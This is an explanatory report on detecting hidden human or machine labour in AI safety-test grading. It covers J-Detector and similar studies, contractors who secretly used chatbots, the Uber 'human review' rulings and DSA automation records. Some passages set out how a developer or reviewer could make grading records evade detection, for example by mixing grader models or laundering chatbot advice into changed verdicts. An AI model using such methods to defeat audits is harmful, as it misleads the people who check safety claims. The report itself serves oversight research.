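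Workers often can't help investigators any further. Privacy International found that many are never told whom they are labelling data for, or what it is for. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, so a worker's payslip may carry the name of a firm that has never dealt with the developer. Grace was better placed than most, because she used Meta's own software and knew who the client was. Because she used that software, Meta also held records of her work, which an auditor could reasonably request along with invoices.

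Developers also move work between suppliers, so reporters shouldn't assume that layoffs of data workers, like those at GlobalLogic and Sama, mean machines have taken over the grading. When Google dropped Appen, it said the work would go to new suppliers.

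## Can the labels themselves show whether a person or a model made them?

If no worker comes forward, an outsider may still have the labels. Judgment detection means classifying a batch of scores as human or machine using only the scores and the items scored. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defined the task partly with academic peer review in mind. A reviewer who lets a chatbot score a paper can write "N/A" in the comment box, leaving no text to check for machine-written prose. Safety graders often record only a verdict, so their work has the same problem.

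A batch might be 16 chatbot replies and their scores, all from the same judge. The method works only if models and people judge differently. For example, LLM judges tend to favour long, polished and confident answers. Many people like long answers too, so one high score for a long answer proves nothing, but the same preference throughout a batch is better evidence.

### How J-Detector works

Li and colleagues built a program called J-Detector, which uses three groups of features for each item:

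- **The scores.** If a judge gives several scores per item, such as helpfulness and verbosity, people and models tend to combine them differently.
- **A second model's opinion.** A small open model, Qwen3-8B, rates the same item for things like style, wording and format, and on the aspects that the original judge scored. Language models share some biases, so a suspicious score that follows Qwen's ratings is evidence of a machine.
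- **Simple measurements of the text.** These include its length, the variety of its vocabulary, how hard it is to read, how complicated its grammar is, and how often it uses hedging words such as "possibly".

An ordinary classifier then combines the features. One of its three versions is a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. Li and colleagues trained it on more than 60,000 examples per dataset, all of known origin.

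The classifier assigns each item a number that rises with the likelihood that a machine scored it. J-Detector adds up these numbers over the batch, so weak evidence from many items can become strong. Suppose each of 16 scores makes a machine 1.5 times as likely as a person. If the scores are independent evidence, together they make a machine about 660 times as likely (1.5 to the 16th power). Real batches are much less clear, because some scores point the other way and the evidence isn't independent. A strict human judge who dislikes short answers would mislead the classifier on many items, and adding up the numbers would make the mistake look more certain.

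### Results on four datasets

Li and colleagues took four public datasets of human judgements and had 20 language models judge the same kinds of material. In the main experiment, each batch contained four judgements. They measured detection with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged batches that were machine-made) and recall (the share of machine-made batches that were flagged). The table gives the F1 range across the three versions of J-Detector, alongside the result for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that was given only the scores.

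| Dataset | What the judge provides | F1 for J-Detector | F1 for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores for one chatbot reply | 99.5–99.8% | 98.1% |
| NeurIPS reviews | Five scores for one research paper | 97.0–98.7% | 96.2% |
| ANTIQUE | A relevance ranking of three answers | 82.6–85.4% | 30.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | One comparison of two chatbot replies | 68.1–74.0% | 50.9% |

On HelpSteer2 and the NeurIPS reviews, the scores alone were nearly enough to tell human judges from models. When a judge gives five scores at once, the relationships among them reveal a lot. On ANTIQUE and HelpSteer3, where the judge provides much less, RoBERTa did poorly, and J-Detector did better because it compared the judgement with the text. J-Detector's result on HelpSteer3 is still weak, since random guessing would get about 50% if human and model batches were equally common.

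Asking a chatbot doesn't work either. Li and colleagues had a language model decide whether a person or a machine had made a batch of judgments, and its F1 stayed close to 50% on all four datasets.

### What makes detection easier or harder

Bigger batches help. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9% for a single judgement to 85.0% for sixteen.

Human and model labels are harder to tell apart when each item has fewer scores. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the five scores in each NeurIPS review, detection F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%. A coarser scale also makes detection harder. HelpSteer3's judges choose from seven steps, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Merging these into three steps (first better, tie, second better) cut F1 from 72.9% to 57.7%, which is not much better than guessing.

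The largest drop came from mixing models. Li and colleagues drew two, three, five or ten models at random and combined their judgements in both the training and the test data. On HelpSteer2, F1 fell from 99.8% to 66.9%, probably because models judge differently from one another, which leaves no single machine pattern for the classifier to learn. For example, in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a study of what judges reward, three of the four models had a bias about the length of a response, but the other, Skywork, didn't. F1 fell much less on the NeurIPS reviews, which suggests that models resemble one another more when they review papers.

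Li and colleagues summarise most of these effects in a formula:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × ln S × Δ²)

Here m is the number of items in the batch, d is the number of scores per item, and S is the number of steps on the scale. Δ measures how far apart human and machine judgements are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and β is a constant that depends on the dataset and the model. Because Δ is squared, the detector needs four times as many scores when Δ halves.

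The formula gives the direction of each effect, but it can't predict how well detection will work on a new task. A batch of four from HelpSteer2 has 4 × 5 × ln 5, or about 32 units of evidence, and a batch of sixteen from HelpSteer3 has 16 × 1 × ln 7, or about 31. But F1 was above 99% for HelpSteer2 and 85% for HelpSteer3. The difference must lie in β and Δ, which an outsider can estimate only with labels of known origin from the same task.

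Without such labels, a detector may mistake a feature of the dataset for a sign of a machine. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of LLM judges' preferences, compared simple rules of thumb with the reference labels in 17 datasets. Always choosing the more verbose of two responses matched 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. A detector that had learned to treat a preference for long answers as a sign of a machine would therefore flag an accurate judge on Nectar as a possible machine.

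A small sample of known labels isn't enough to fix this. In a test that imitated a new conference with only 60 training examples, J-Detector scored 64.4% on the NeurIPS reviews, compared with at least 97% in the main experiment. Combining it with a program that read the reviews' text raised the score to 74.6%.

### Can a model take a person's place?

Other researchers have tested when a model's labels are good enough to use instead of a person's. Their tests also give some idea of how easily a model's labels could pass for a human grader's.

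*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It sets one person aside and counts how often the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often that person agrees with them at least as well as the model does.

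Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. The model matches Ben and Carla better than Ann does on 12 replies, Ann matches them better on 8, and the two tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as Ann on 92% of replies, and she does at least as well as the model on 88%. With only 100 replies, that four-point lead could easily be luck. But because models are cheap, Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to subtract a margin from the person's figure. With a margin of 10 points, the model's figure has to be significantly above 78%. A standard paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the model beats Ann. Without the margin, the p-value would be about 0.19, which is too high to conclude that the model beats her.

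The test repeats this for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the model beats at least half of the people, researchers can justify using it in place of a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, took their inspiration from the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a person can't tell it from a human in conversation. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement:

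alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha's scale works like that of Fleiss's kappa. He and colleagues calculated alpha for a group of people, then replaced one person at a time with a model and recalculated it. If alpha hardly changes, the model agrees with the group about as well as the person it replaced. They based the change they would tolerate on the gap between two separate groups of people, reasoning that a machine needn't resemble people more closely than people resemble each other.

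They tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small model now well out of date, on 100 items from each of two datasets. In this kind of test, a low p-value is evidence that the groups are the same, the reverse of the usual reading. The model passed on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) and failed on PolitiFact, where people had rated the truthfulness of politicians' statements (p = 0.155).

The PolitiFact failure doesn't show that the test detected the machine, because the people agreed too little with each other for a test of agreement to reveal much. Alpha was 0.098 for the people alone and 0.100 with the model in the group, and even random labels only reduced it to 0.090. The choice of labels was a better clue that a machine was involved. The model stayed near the middle of the scale and avoided strong verdicts such as "true" and "false", which people chose more often.

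The MovieLens result also deserves some scepticism. He and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same 100 items, and the p-value tended to fall as they took more resamples. Resampling can't add evidence about the raters, so the p-value makes the result look stronger than 100 items can justify.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) fix some of these problems in *AltRA-Test*. Their test also replaces one human label with the model's and measures the change in alpha, but it doesn't need the same people to have labelled every item. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes PolitiFact.

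Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement within the group was higher with the model included than without it.

That last result matters for detection because a model can pass by being better than the people it replaces. Omar and colleagues test only whether agreement gets worse, so they accept such a model. The test by He and colleagues checks for a change in either direction, so a model that made the group much more consistent would fail. The two-way test is better for detecting hidden machine labeling, because unusually high agreement among tired contractors, on a task where people normally disagree, would be a good reason for suspicion.

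Even the two-way version measures only how much graders agree, so it could miss a machine that makes mistakes as often as a person but always in the same way, like the filter that flagged refusals for mentioning bombs. Someone who read the mistakes would be more likely to notice the pattern.

### Why better models are harder to detect

J-Detector identifies machine labels by the biases of the models that made them, so it works less well as models come to judge more like people. Li and colleagues ranked 20 models by how easy they were to detect. Commercial models were generally harder to detect than open ones, larger models were harder than smaller ones in the same family, and models built for reasoning or judging were harder than ordinary ones. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a public ranking of which models people prefer to chat with, were also harder to detect. All 20 models date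 from 2025 or earlier, so today's graders are probably even harder to detect.

Stronger evidence comes from yes/no labels, which are common in safety testing. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. All three labelled 100 texts per study by hand and had 13 models do the same under identical instructions. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the people's average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

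The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the third person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. A detector that looks for mistakes no person would make will find few if the model's disagreements are on texts that people disagree about anyway.

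Clear instructions narrow the gap further. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study with better definitions and explicit exclusions, and agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between several recent models and the people was between 0.54 and 0.64. Developers should write careful rules for their safety graders, but doing so will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether people or models applied them.

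The three people were the researchers, who had no training or practice round, so a trained team might have agreed with each other more than the models did. The study also used political texts rather than safety tests.

Omar and colleagues' results on datasets closer to safety are mixed. On ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to chatbots, people agreed well (alpha 0.72), and replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro left agreement at 0.73. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, human alpha was only 0.20, and ten of the eleven models lowered it. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent commercial model, cut it to 0.06. Replacing one person in a panel of three with a random labeller would cut it to roughly 0.07, because only one of the three pairs would still agree more than chance. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as a random labeller would.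 No model passed on Measuring Hate Speech either.

So current models' answers to safety questions can sometimes be distinguished from people's. But to detect the difference, an outsider needs labels from a group of people on the same items, and developers rarely publish those.

### How often would a positive result be wrong?

Detectors look more reliable in experiments than they would be in an investigation. Researchers usually test them on data that contains plenty of both kinds of label, but in practice one kind may be rare.

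Suppose an outsider examines 1,000 safety tests that developers say a model graded, but people secretly graded 20 of them. The true number of such tests is unknown and could be zero. Suppose the outsider uses a detector with an F1 of 85%, like J-Detector's on sixteen comparisons from HelpSteer3. If the experiment contained equal numbers of human and machine batches, that score could mean that the detector finds 85% of the human-graded tests and wrongly flags 15% of the machine-graded ones.

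The detector would flag 17 of the 20 human-graded tests as human-graded, but it would also flag 147 of the 980 machine-graded tests. Of its 164 flags, 147 (90%) would be false.

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Human-graded tests found | Machine-graded tests wrongly flagged | Human-graded tests among the 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
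|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 20 | 17 | 147 | 90% |
| 85% | 15% | 300 | 255 | 105 | 29% |
| 95% | 5% | 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 20 | 12 | 1 | 8% |

Improving the detector from 85% to 95% helps surprisingly little. The last detector misses eight of the 20 human-graded tests, but it is by far the best for making accusations because it almost never flags an innocent developer.

Detectors that read text already aim to flag very little human writing by mistake. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports how many machine-written peer reviews its detector finds when it may wrongly flag only 1% or 0.1% of human ones. Li and colleagues don't report such figures for J-Detector.

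Researchers need many examples of known origin to get a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of AI's effect on peer review, used 110,080 reviews from before 2023, when few reviewers could have used a chatbot. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 110 of these reviews scored above it. Nobody has a comparable collection of safety labels. To detect hidden human labour, an outsider needs grades known to come from a machine, which are easier to get because anyone can run a model as a grader. But the false-alarm rate would apply only if the developer's grader, instructions and test items were similar to the outsider's.

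A weak detector can still help an investigator decide where to look. In the first row of the table, a flagged test has about a one in ten chance of being human-graded, compared with one in fifty before it was flagged. That would justify asking the developer about that test first, but not publishing its name.

The outsider might check a flag by running the detector on another batch from the same test. This works if the first result was wrong by chance. If the developer's unusual marking rules make a machine's grades look human, the second batch will produce the same error.

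Detection research in 2026 has mostly focused on written text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey from March 2026, presents J-Detector as its example of how to detect automated judgements. There doesn't seem to be a newer detector that works from scores alone.

### Trying it on a safety test

The biggest obstacle is that developers seldom publish the individual scores. A model report usually gives only a percentage for each test, such as a 3% failure rate, and judgment detection can't be done on a percentage. J-Detector needs each reply together with its grade. Developers have good reasons to keep replies to weapons tests secret.

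If a developer did publish its grades, many would be yes or no. By Li and colleagues' formula, a yes/no verdict carries ln 2 units of evidence, while the five scores in HelpSteer2 carry 5 × ln 5, nearly twelve times as much. The formula overstates the evidence in a yes/no verdict because it ignores how lopsided safety results are. If 97% of replies pass, most of the labels will be the same word, whether a human or a machine wrote them.

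It is possible to detect machine-made yes/no labels if the data are detailed enough. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) could usually distinguish real raters from simulated ones who copied GPT-4's verdicts on hateful comments. They had five labels for every comment and knew which worker gave each one. A published safety test would normally have only one final label per reply and would not identify who gave it.

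J-Detector has also learned to recognise only some of the machines that grade safety tests, because all 20 of its judges were language models that wrote out a judgement. More than half of the red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used a classifier. Nobody knows whether a classifier's verdicts would look like a language model's or like those of the people who labelled its training examples. If they look like the people's, the detector could wrongly suggest that people made labels that were honestly reported as automated.

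Labels are harder still to classify when a model and people both produced them, which is probably the most common arrangement. In the hypothetical fake news test, a model graded 10,000 transcripts and people changed 100 of the grades. A random batch of 16 labels would contain no changed label about 85% of the time. The detector would classify the grading as machine-made, which is correct for 99% of the labels, but the published failure rate depended on the 100 that people changed.

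Checking only the 300 reported failures wouldn't help much, because the machine had flagged each of them before a person agreed. People changed only 100 labels, and nothing in the published data distinguishes those from the 9,600 that the machine passed by itself. Text detectors have a similar weakness. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, the detector MELD flagged almost every review written by a model, but only 39.5% of those written by a person and polished by a model.

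A more direct way to find the changes would be to rerun the developer's grader on the same replies and examine the labels that differ. This requires the grader, its instructions and the replies, which usually only people inside the company have.

A developer that wanted to hide people's work could also make detection harder. It could grade with several models, which cut J-Detector's F1 on HelpSteer2 by a third, or use people only for borderline cases, where Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models disagree most anyway. Neither would look suspicious, because both are also sensible ways to improve grading.

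## How is machine work passed off as human judgement found out?

Hidden machine labour is machine work that someone presents as a person's. The developer may be the one deceived, because the person with the most reason to use a chatbot secretly is often a freelancer who works for an intermediary and earns more by finishing faster. A developer could then publish "human" grades in good faith when a model had produced some of them. Dias found that some of the Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta got their answers from ChatGPT.

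### Contractors who used AI to train AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI on work meant to improve OpenAI's models. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on different OpenAI projects. According to one document, a project can include more than 10,000 contractors.

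A week earlier, 404 Media had described one such project, Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. They check, for example, that ChatGPT isn't too sycophantic. The work resembles safety grading, but it is meant to improve the product rather than produce a published test score.

Some contractors review the work of others for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many em dashes) and work that arrives very quickly. Their instructions include "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The instructions ban GPTZero and every other AI detector as unreliable, and forbid reviewers to use AI themselves, even Grammarly or a translation tool. Reviewers must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for."

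The secrecy makes sense, but a contractor who writes quickly and neatly could lose the job without learning what to rebut. Nobody has published how often these reviewers are right. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples on Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that "Usually the answer is yes". Those answers are weak evidence of the reviewers' accuracy, since people post only examples that already look suspicious, and the colleagues who answer are guessing too.

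Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the intermediary that two of the contractors worked for, didn't dispute that this happens. It told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

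In its reply, Mercor didn't say how many people it had removed, and the number would be hard to interpret anyway. If an intermediary removed 100 people from a project of 10,000, perhaps 1% of the workers used AI, or perhaps 30% did and most were careful enough not to be caught.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Checks for machine work would not catch this person, because the ratings were entirely human, even though they were worse than a chatbot's would have been.

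### Measuring how many crowd workers use chatbots

The first well-known estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and is now mainly of historical interest. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

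General-purpose detectors didn't work well. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained a classifier for this one task. Its human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. Its machine examples were 320 summaries of the same abstracts, which ChatGPT wrote from the instructions given to the workers. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen, and 97% of the time when it hadn't seen the abstracts either.

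It then gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being machine-written. Twenty-one (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. These two figures are the source of the often-repeated estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model. Because there were so few summaries, the real uncertainty is wider, with margins of error running from 20% at the bottom of the lower estimate to 61% at the top of the higher one.

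The researchers also recorded every keystroke and paste, which the classifier never saw. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier marked all five as human. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still mark all five correctly about one time in 20.

Pasting alone is weak evidence of machine use, since many workers pasted sentences from the abstract and rearranged them. The researchers therefore measured the longest run of text that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, that run was less than a tenth as long as the abstract, so most of the text probably came from somewhere else. The classifier had flagged ten of these.

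A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform built for academic research, and estimated language model use at 33% to 35% among 168 workers. They then gave 720 workers different instructions and obstacles to using language models. Among workers with neither, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use language models and showed them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text. A polite request to summarise "in your own words" made no clear difference. Current chatbots can read images, so images are probably a much weaker obstacle now.

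Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was a poor way to find out. Two strict checks, for impossibly fast work and for leftover text from ChatGPT's website, caught 31 people, but only 11 of them admitted it. Blocking copy and paste removed one of the best clues about who had used a chatbot anyway.

An ordinary quality check wouldn't have caught these workers either. The summaries that the classifier marked as machine-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so a client who paid for quality alone would have rewarded the people who cheated. The machine-written summaries were also much more alike, and the client would have received a less varied set without noticing.

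Newer estimates differ widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, accepting only people in the United States with approval ratings above 98%. Its checks flagged four of 50 respondents on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). Twenty of the Mechanical Turk respondents and none of the Prolific respondents had closely related internet addresses, so one person or group may have been running many accounts. The samples are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and requiring high approval ratings evidently offered no protection.

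Anthropic's 2022 red teamers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, finished their work before ChatGPT existed, so there is no need to doubt that people made their ratings. Anyone who repeated the study on Mechanical Turk today would have to show that people made the ratings.

Researchers don't always look for machine-written answers, or act on them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Only 44 had noticed answers written by a model, though the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Twenty-eight of the 44 had recognised the writing style, 14 had noticed that different workers sent in very similar answers, and nine had been told by workers. Six of the 44 kept the machine-written answers in their data without treating them differently.

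### Ratings without any writing

Most of these clues are in prose, but a safety grader may only click "safe" or "unsafe". Investigators can't reliably tell from such labels alone whether a person or a machine produced them, so they need records of how the work was done.

Timing records can expose careless grading. A 500-word reply takes about two minutes to read, so someone who grades it in 15 seconds hasn't read it properly. But a person clicking at random would be just as fast, and a careful cheat can get an answer from a chatbot on a phone and wait two minutes before submitting it. Shared internet addresses and identical mistakes across supposedly separate workers are better evidence of a machine or a coordinated group. The intermediary usually holds these records. The most detailed ones, such as the keystroke logs that noyb complained about at Outlier, also invade workers' privacy.

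Clients often slip in questions with known answers to catch careless workers, but a capable chatbot would pass most of these. A client who suspects chatbots could instead plant items that popular models get wrong, which might include refusals that the models label harmful because they mention bombs. Suppose people grade 90% of such items correctly and a popular chatbot 30%. On 20 items, an honest grader would get about 18 right and someone copying the chatbot about six. The client would need to replace the items whenever the chatbots improved.

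If contractors copy even a modest share of their labels from a chatbot, they can distort the figure that readers use to judge an automated grader. Suppose a developer pays contractors to label replies and compares their labels with its grader's. Contractors who read the replies agree with the grader 85% of the time, but a third of the labels come from a chatbot that agrees with it 98% of the time because the two models have similar tendencies. The developer would measure 89% agreement and report it in good faith.

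### Uber's human reviewers

A company can also use nominal human review, in which real, named employees approve a machine's decisions without exercising any judgement about them. In a Dutch case against Uber, judges had to decide what would prove that the reviewers had exercised judgement.

The EU's GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect a person. Four Uber drivers argued that the company had broken this rule by closing their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud. A specialist team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm.

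In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its reviews because the drivers hadn't contested it. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that in Dutch civil cases, a statement the other side doesn't contest counts as proven. Uber therefore didn't have to show that the reviews had been thorough.

The drivers appealed, and on April 4, 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about three of them. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the judges that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that the two employees followed internal protocols requiring them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. The judges wanted evidence that the employees' review had influenced the outcome, and Uber hadn't explained how it did.

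It counted against Uber that it hadn't contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, records that Uber said its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case. But Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and then decided what to do. It also hadn't made clear how well qualified the reviewers were, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown the human part to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

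The fourth driver lost this part of the case. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the judges found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The judges left open whether the employees in Kraków had approved everything without looking, but decided that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show that they hadn't. Uber also failed to persuade them that trade secrets justified refusing to give the three drivers any information about how the decisions were made. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

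Uber's human reviews are in dispute again. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automatic account closures between 2018 and 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". This finding is stronger than the court's because it means that nobody was involved. It covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent closures for low ratings. Uber is appealing, and says that it never automated permanent closures and that its policies include human review (CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

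### What "human-verified" would have to mean

The GDPR rule protects people from decisions about themselves, so it doesn't apply to a grade for a chatbot's reply. But the court's questions about evidence apply to any claim that people checked a machine's work.

Like Uber after the 2021 ruling, a developer that calls its safety results "human-verified" has described a procedure that nobody has been able to contest. Uber's drivers at least knew that the company had never contacted them. When a transcript goes unread, nobody is in the drivers' position to report it, so the evidence has to come from the traces that real reviewers leave, such as changed verdicts, notes and arguments about hard cases. The Kenyan labeller who asked OpenAI's researchers about an ambiguous story left this kind of trace.

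The Dutch regulator has tried to define real review. In a 2025 draft, it argued that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Its final guidance that July also requires them to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. By that standard, a safety reviewer isn't really reviewing if they see only the grader's verdict and a one-line reason, or if they must persuade a manager to delay a launch before changing a grade.

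Simple arithmetic can expose some reviews that were human in name only. If two people are said to have verified 10,000 verdicts between them in a week, working 40 hours each, they had about 29 seconds per verdict. If reading a transcript takes six minutes, they could have read only 800.

The share of verdicts that reviewers changed is more informative, but a low share can be hard to interpret. *DailySafe* reports that its researchers disagreed with their automated grader on about 10% of the conversations they audited. If reviewers on similar work changed only 20 verdicts out of 10,000, their grader might be far better, or they might be approving whatever it said. To find out, the developer could have other people grade 300 of the transcripts without seeing the machine's verdicts. They would disagree with the grader on about 30 if it was as fallible as the one in *DailySafe*, but probably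 on one or none if it was as accurate as the reviewers' few changes implied.

A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same machine verdict first. Uber required two employees to agree, but both were responding to the same fraud alert. In a safety test, two people who each see "safe, 98% confidence" before they open a transcript are likely to agree with the machine, and a report could present their agreement as independent confirmation.

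Reviewers can also use chatbots. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to, because a reviewer under time pressure has the same temptation as the person whose work they are checking. A reviewer who pasted a transcript into a chatbot and used its advice to correct the model grader would leave changed verdicts, plausible notes and a reasonable time on each item. If the chatbot was good, a blind regrade might even support the changes. The developer's records would show a careful human review, although both the original verdicts and the corrections came from models.

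## What can the law force developers to reveal?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws on the most powerful AI models explicitly require a developer to state whether people or machines graded its safety tests. The closest existing duty is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires an online platform that removes or restricts a user's post to report whether a machine found the post and whether a machine made the decision. Researchers have been checking these reports since 2023, so there is good evidence of how companies answer such questions.

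### An entry for every decision

Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to send the affected user a statement of reasons covering the restriction, the facts, the rule that the post broke, how to seek redress, and whether the platform used automated means. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper about what records of decisions should preserve, calls this statement the most developed example of a record with prescribed content for each decision. Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

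The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two mandatory fields on automation. For "automated detection", the platform must answer yes or no. For "automated decision", it must choose between fully automated, partially automated and not automated. The database rejects any other answer, but it accepts a permitted answer even if it is false.

Some of the other fields help outsiders judge whether an answer is plausible. The platform must give the date of the post, the date the decision took effect, and whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative. The dates don't include times, so a decision that took two seconds looks the same as one that took six hours. The entry doesn't link to the post, so a researcher can't read the post and consider whether a machine could have judged it.

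The DSA doesn't apply to safety tests, because a developer that grades its own chatbot's replies isn't restricting anyone's post. But a similar database for these tests would be far more informative than a model report that only calls a test automated. The hypothetical fake news test would produce 10,000 entries, with 9,600 marked "fully automated" and 400 marked "partially automated". Readers still couldn't tell that people had overturned 100 of those 400 verdicts unless the form had another option for decisions in which a person changed the machine's verdict.

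### What the platforms answered

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared these statements, which cover individual decisions, with the platforms' transparency reports, which give totals. The DSA requires both. The periods overlapped only partly, but some of the figures differed by more than that could explain.

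| Platform | What it entered in the database | What it wrote in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automation in any decision | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts were automated |
| TikTok | 95% of removals were automated | 45% of removals were automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions; 99% combined automated detection with a partially automated decision | 94% of removals were automatic |
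| Instagram | No fully automated decisions; 93% combined automated detection with a partially automated decision | 98% of removals were automatic |

X's answers were the least plausible. Its own report implies about 1.5 million automated actions in 54 days, yet it marked all 466,400 of its database entries as involving no automation. Every entry also gave the same date for the content and the decision, so if people did all the work, they acted on every post the day it appeared.

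Other platforms' records make that very hard to believe. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements and found that decisions generally took longer when people were involved. TikTok's median delay in France, where it relied more on manual detection, was over 30 days. Papaevangelou and Votta call X's data unreliable, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) also found that X never reported automated detection.

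X's entries changed little afterwards. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which covers March to October 2024, found that X's delay between publication and decision was still exactly zero. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that X was still marking nearly all its decisions as non-automated in the second half of 2025.

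This doesn't prove that X lied, because software that filled in the same default values for every decision would produce the same pattern. Snapchat made a similar mistake in 2023, when it credited several hundred reports of illegal content to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint under the DSA. No authority had appointed any yet, and Snapchat had probably confused them with an internal programme of the same name. Implausible entries are good evidence that a record is wrong, but finding out why requires access to the company's systems.

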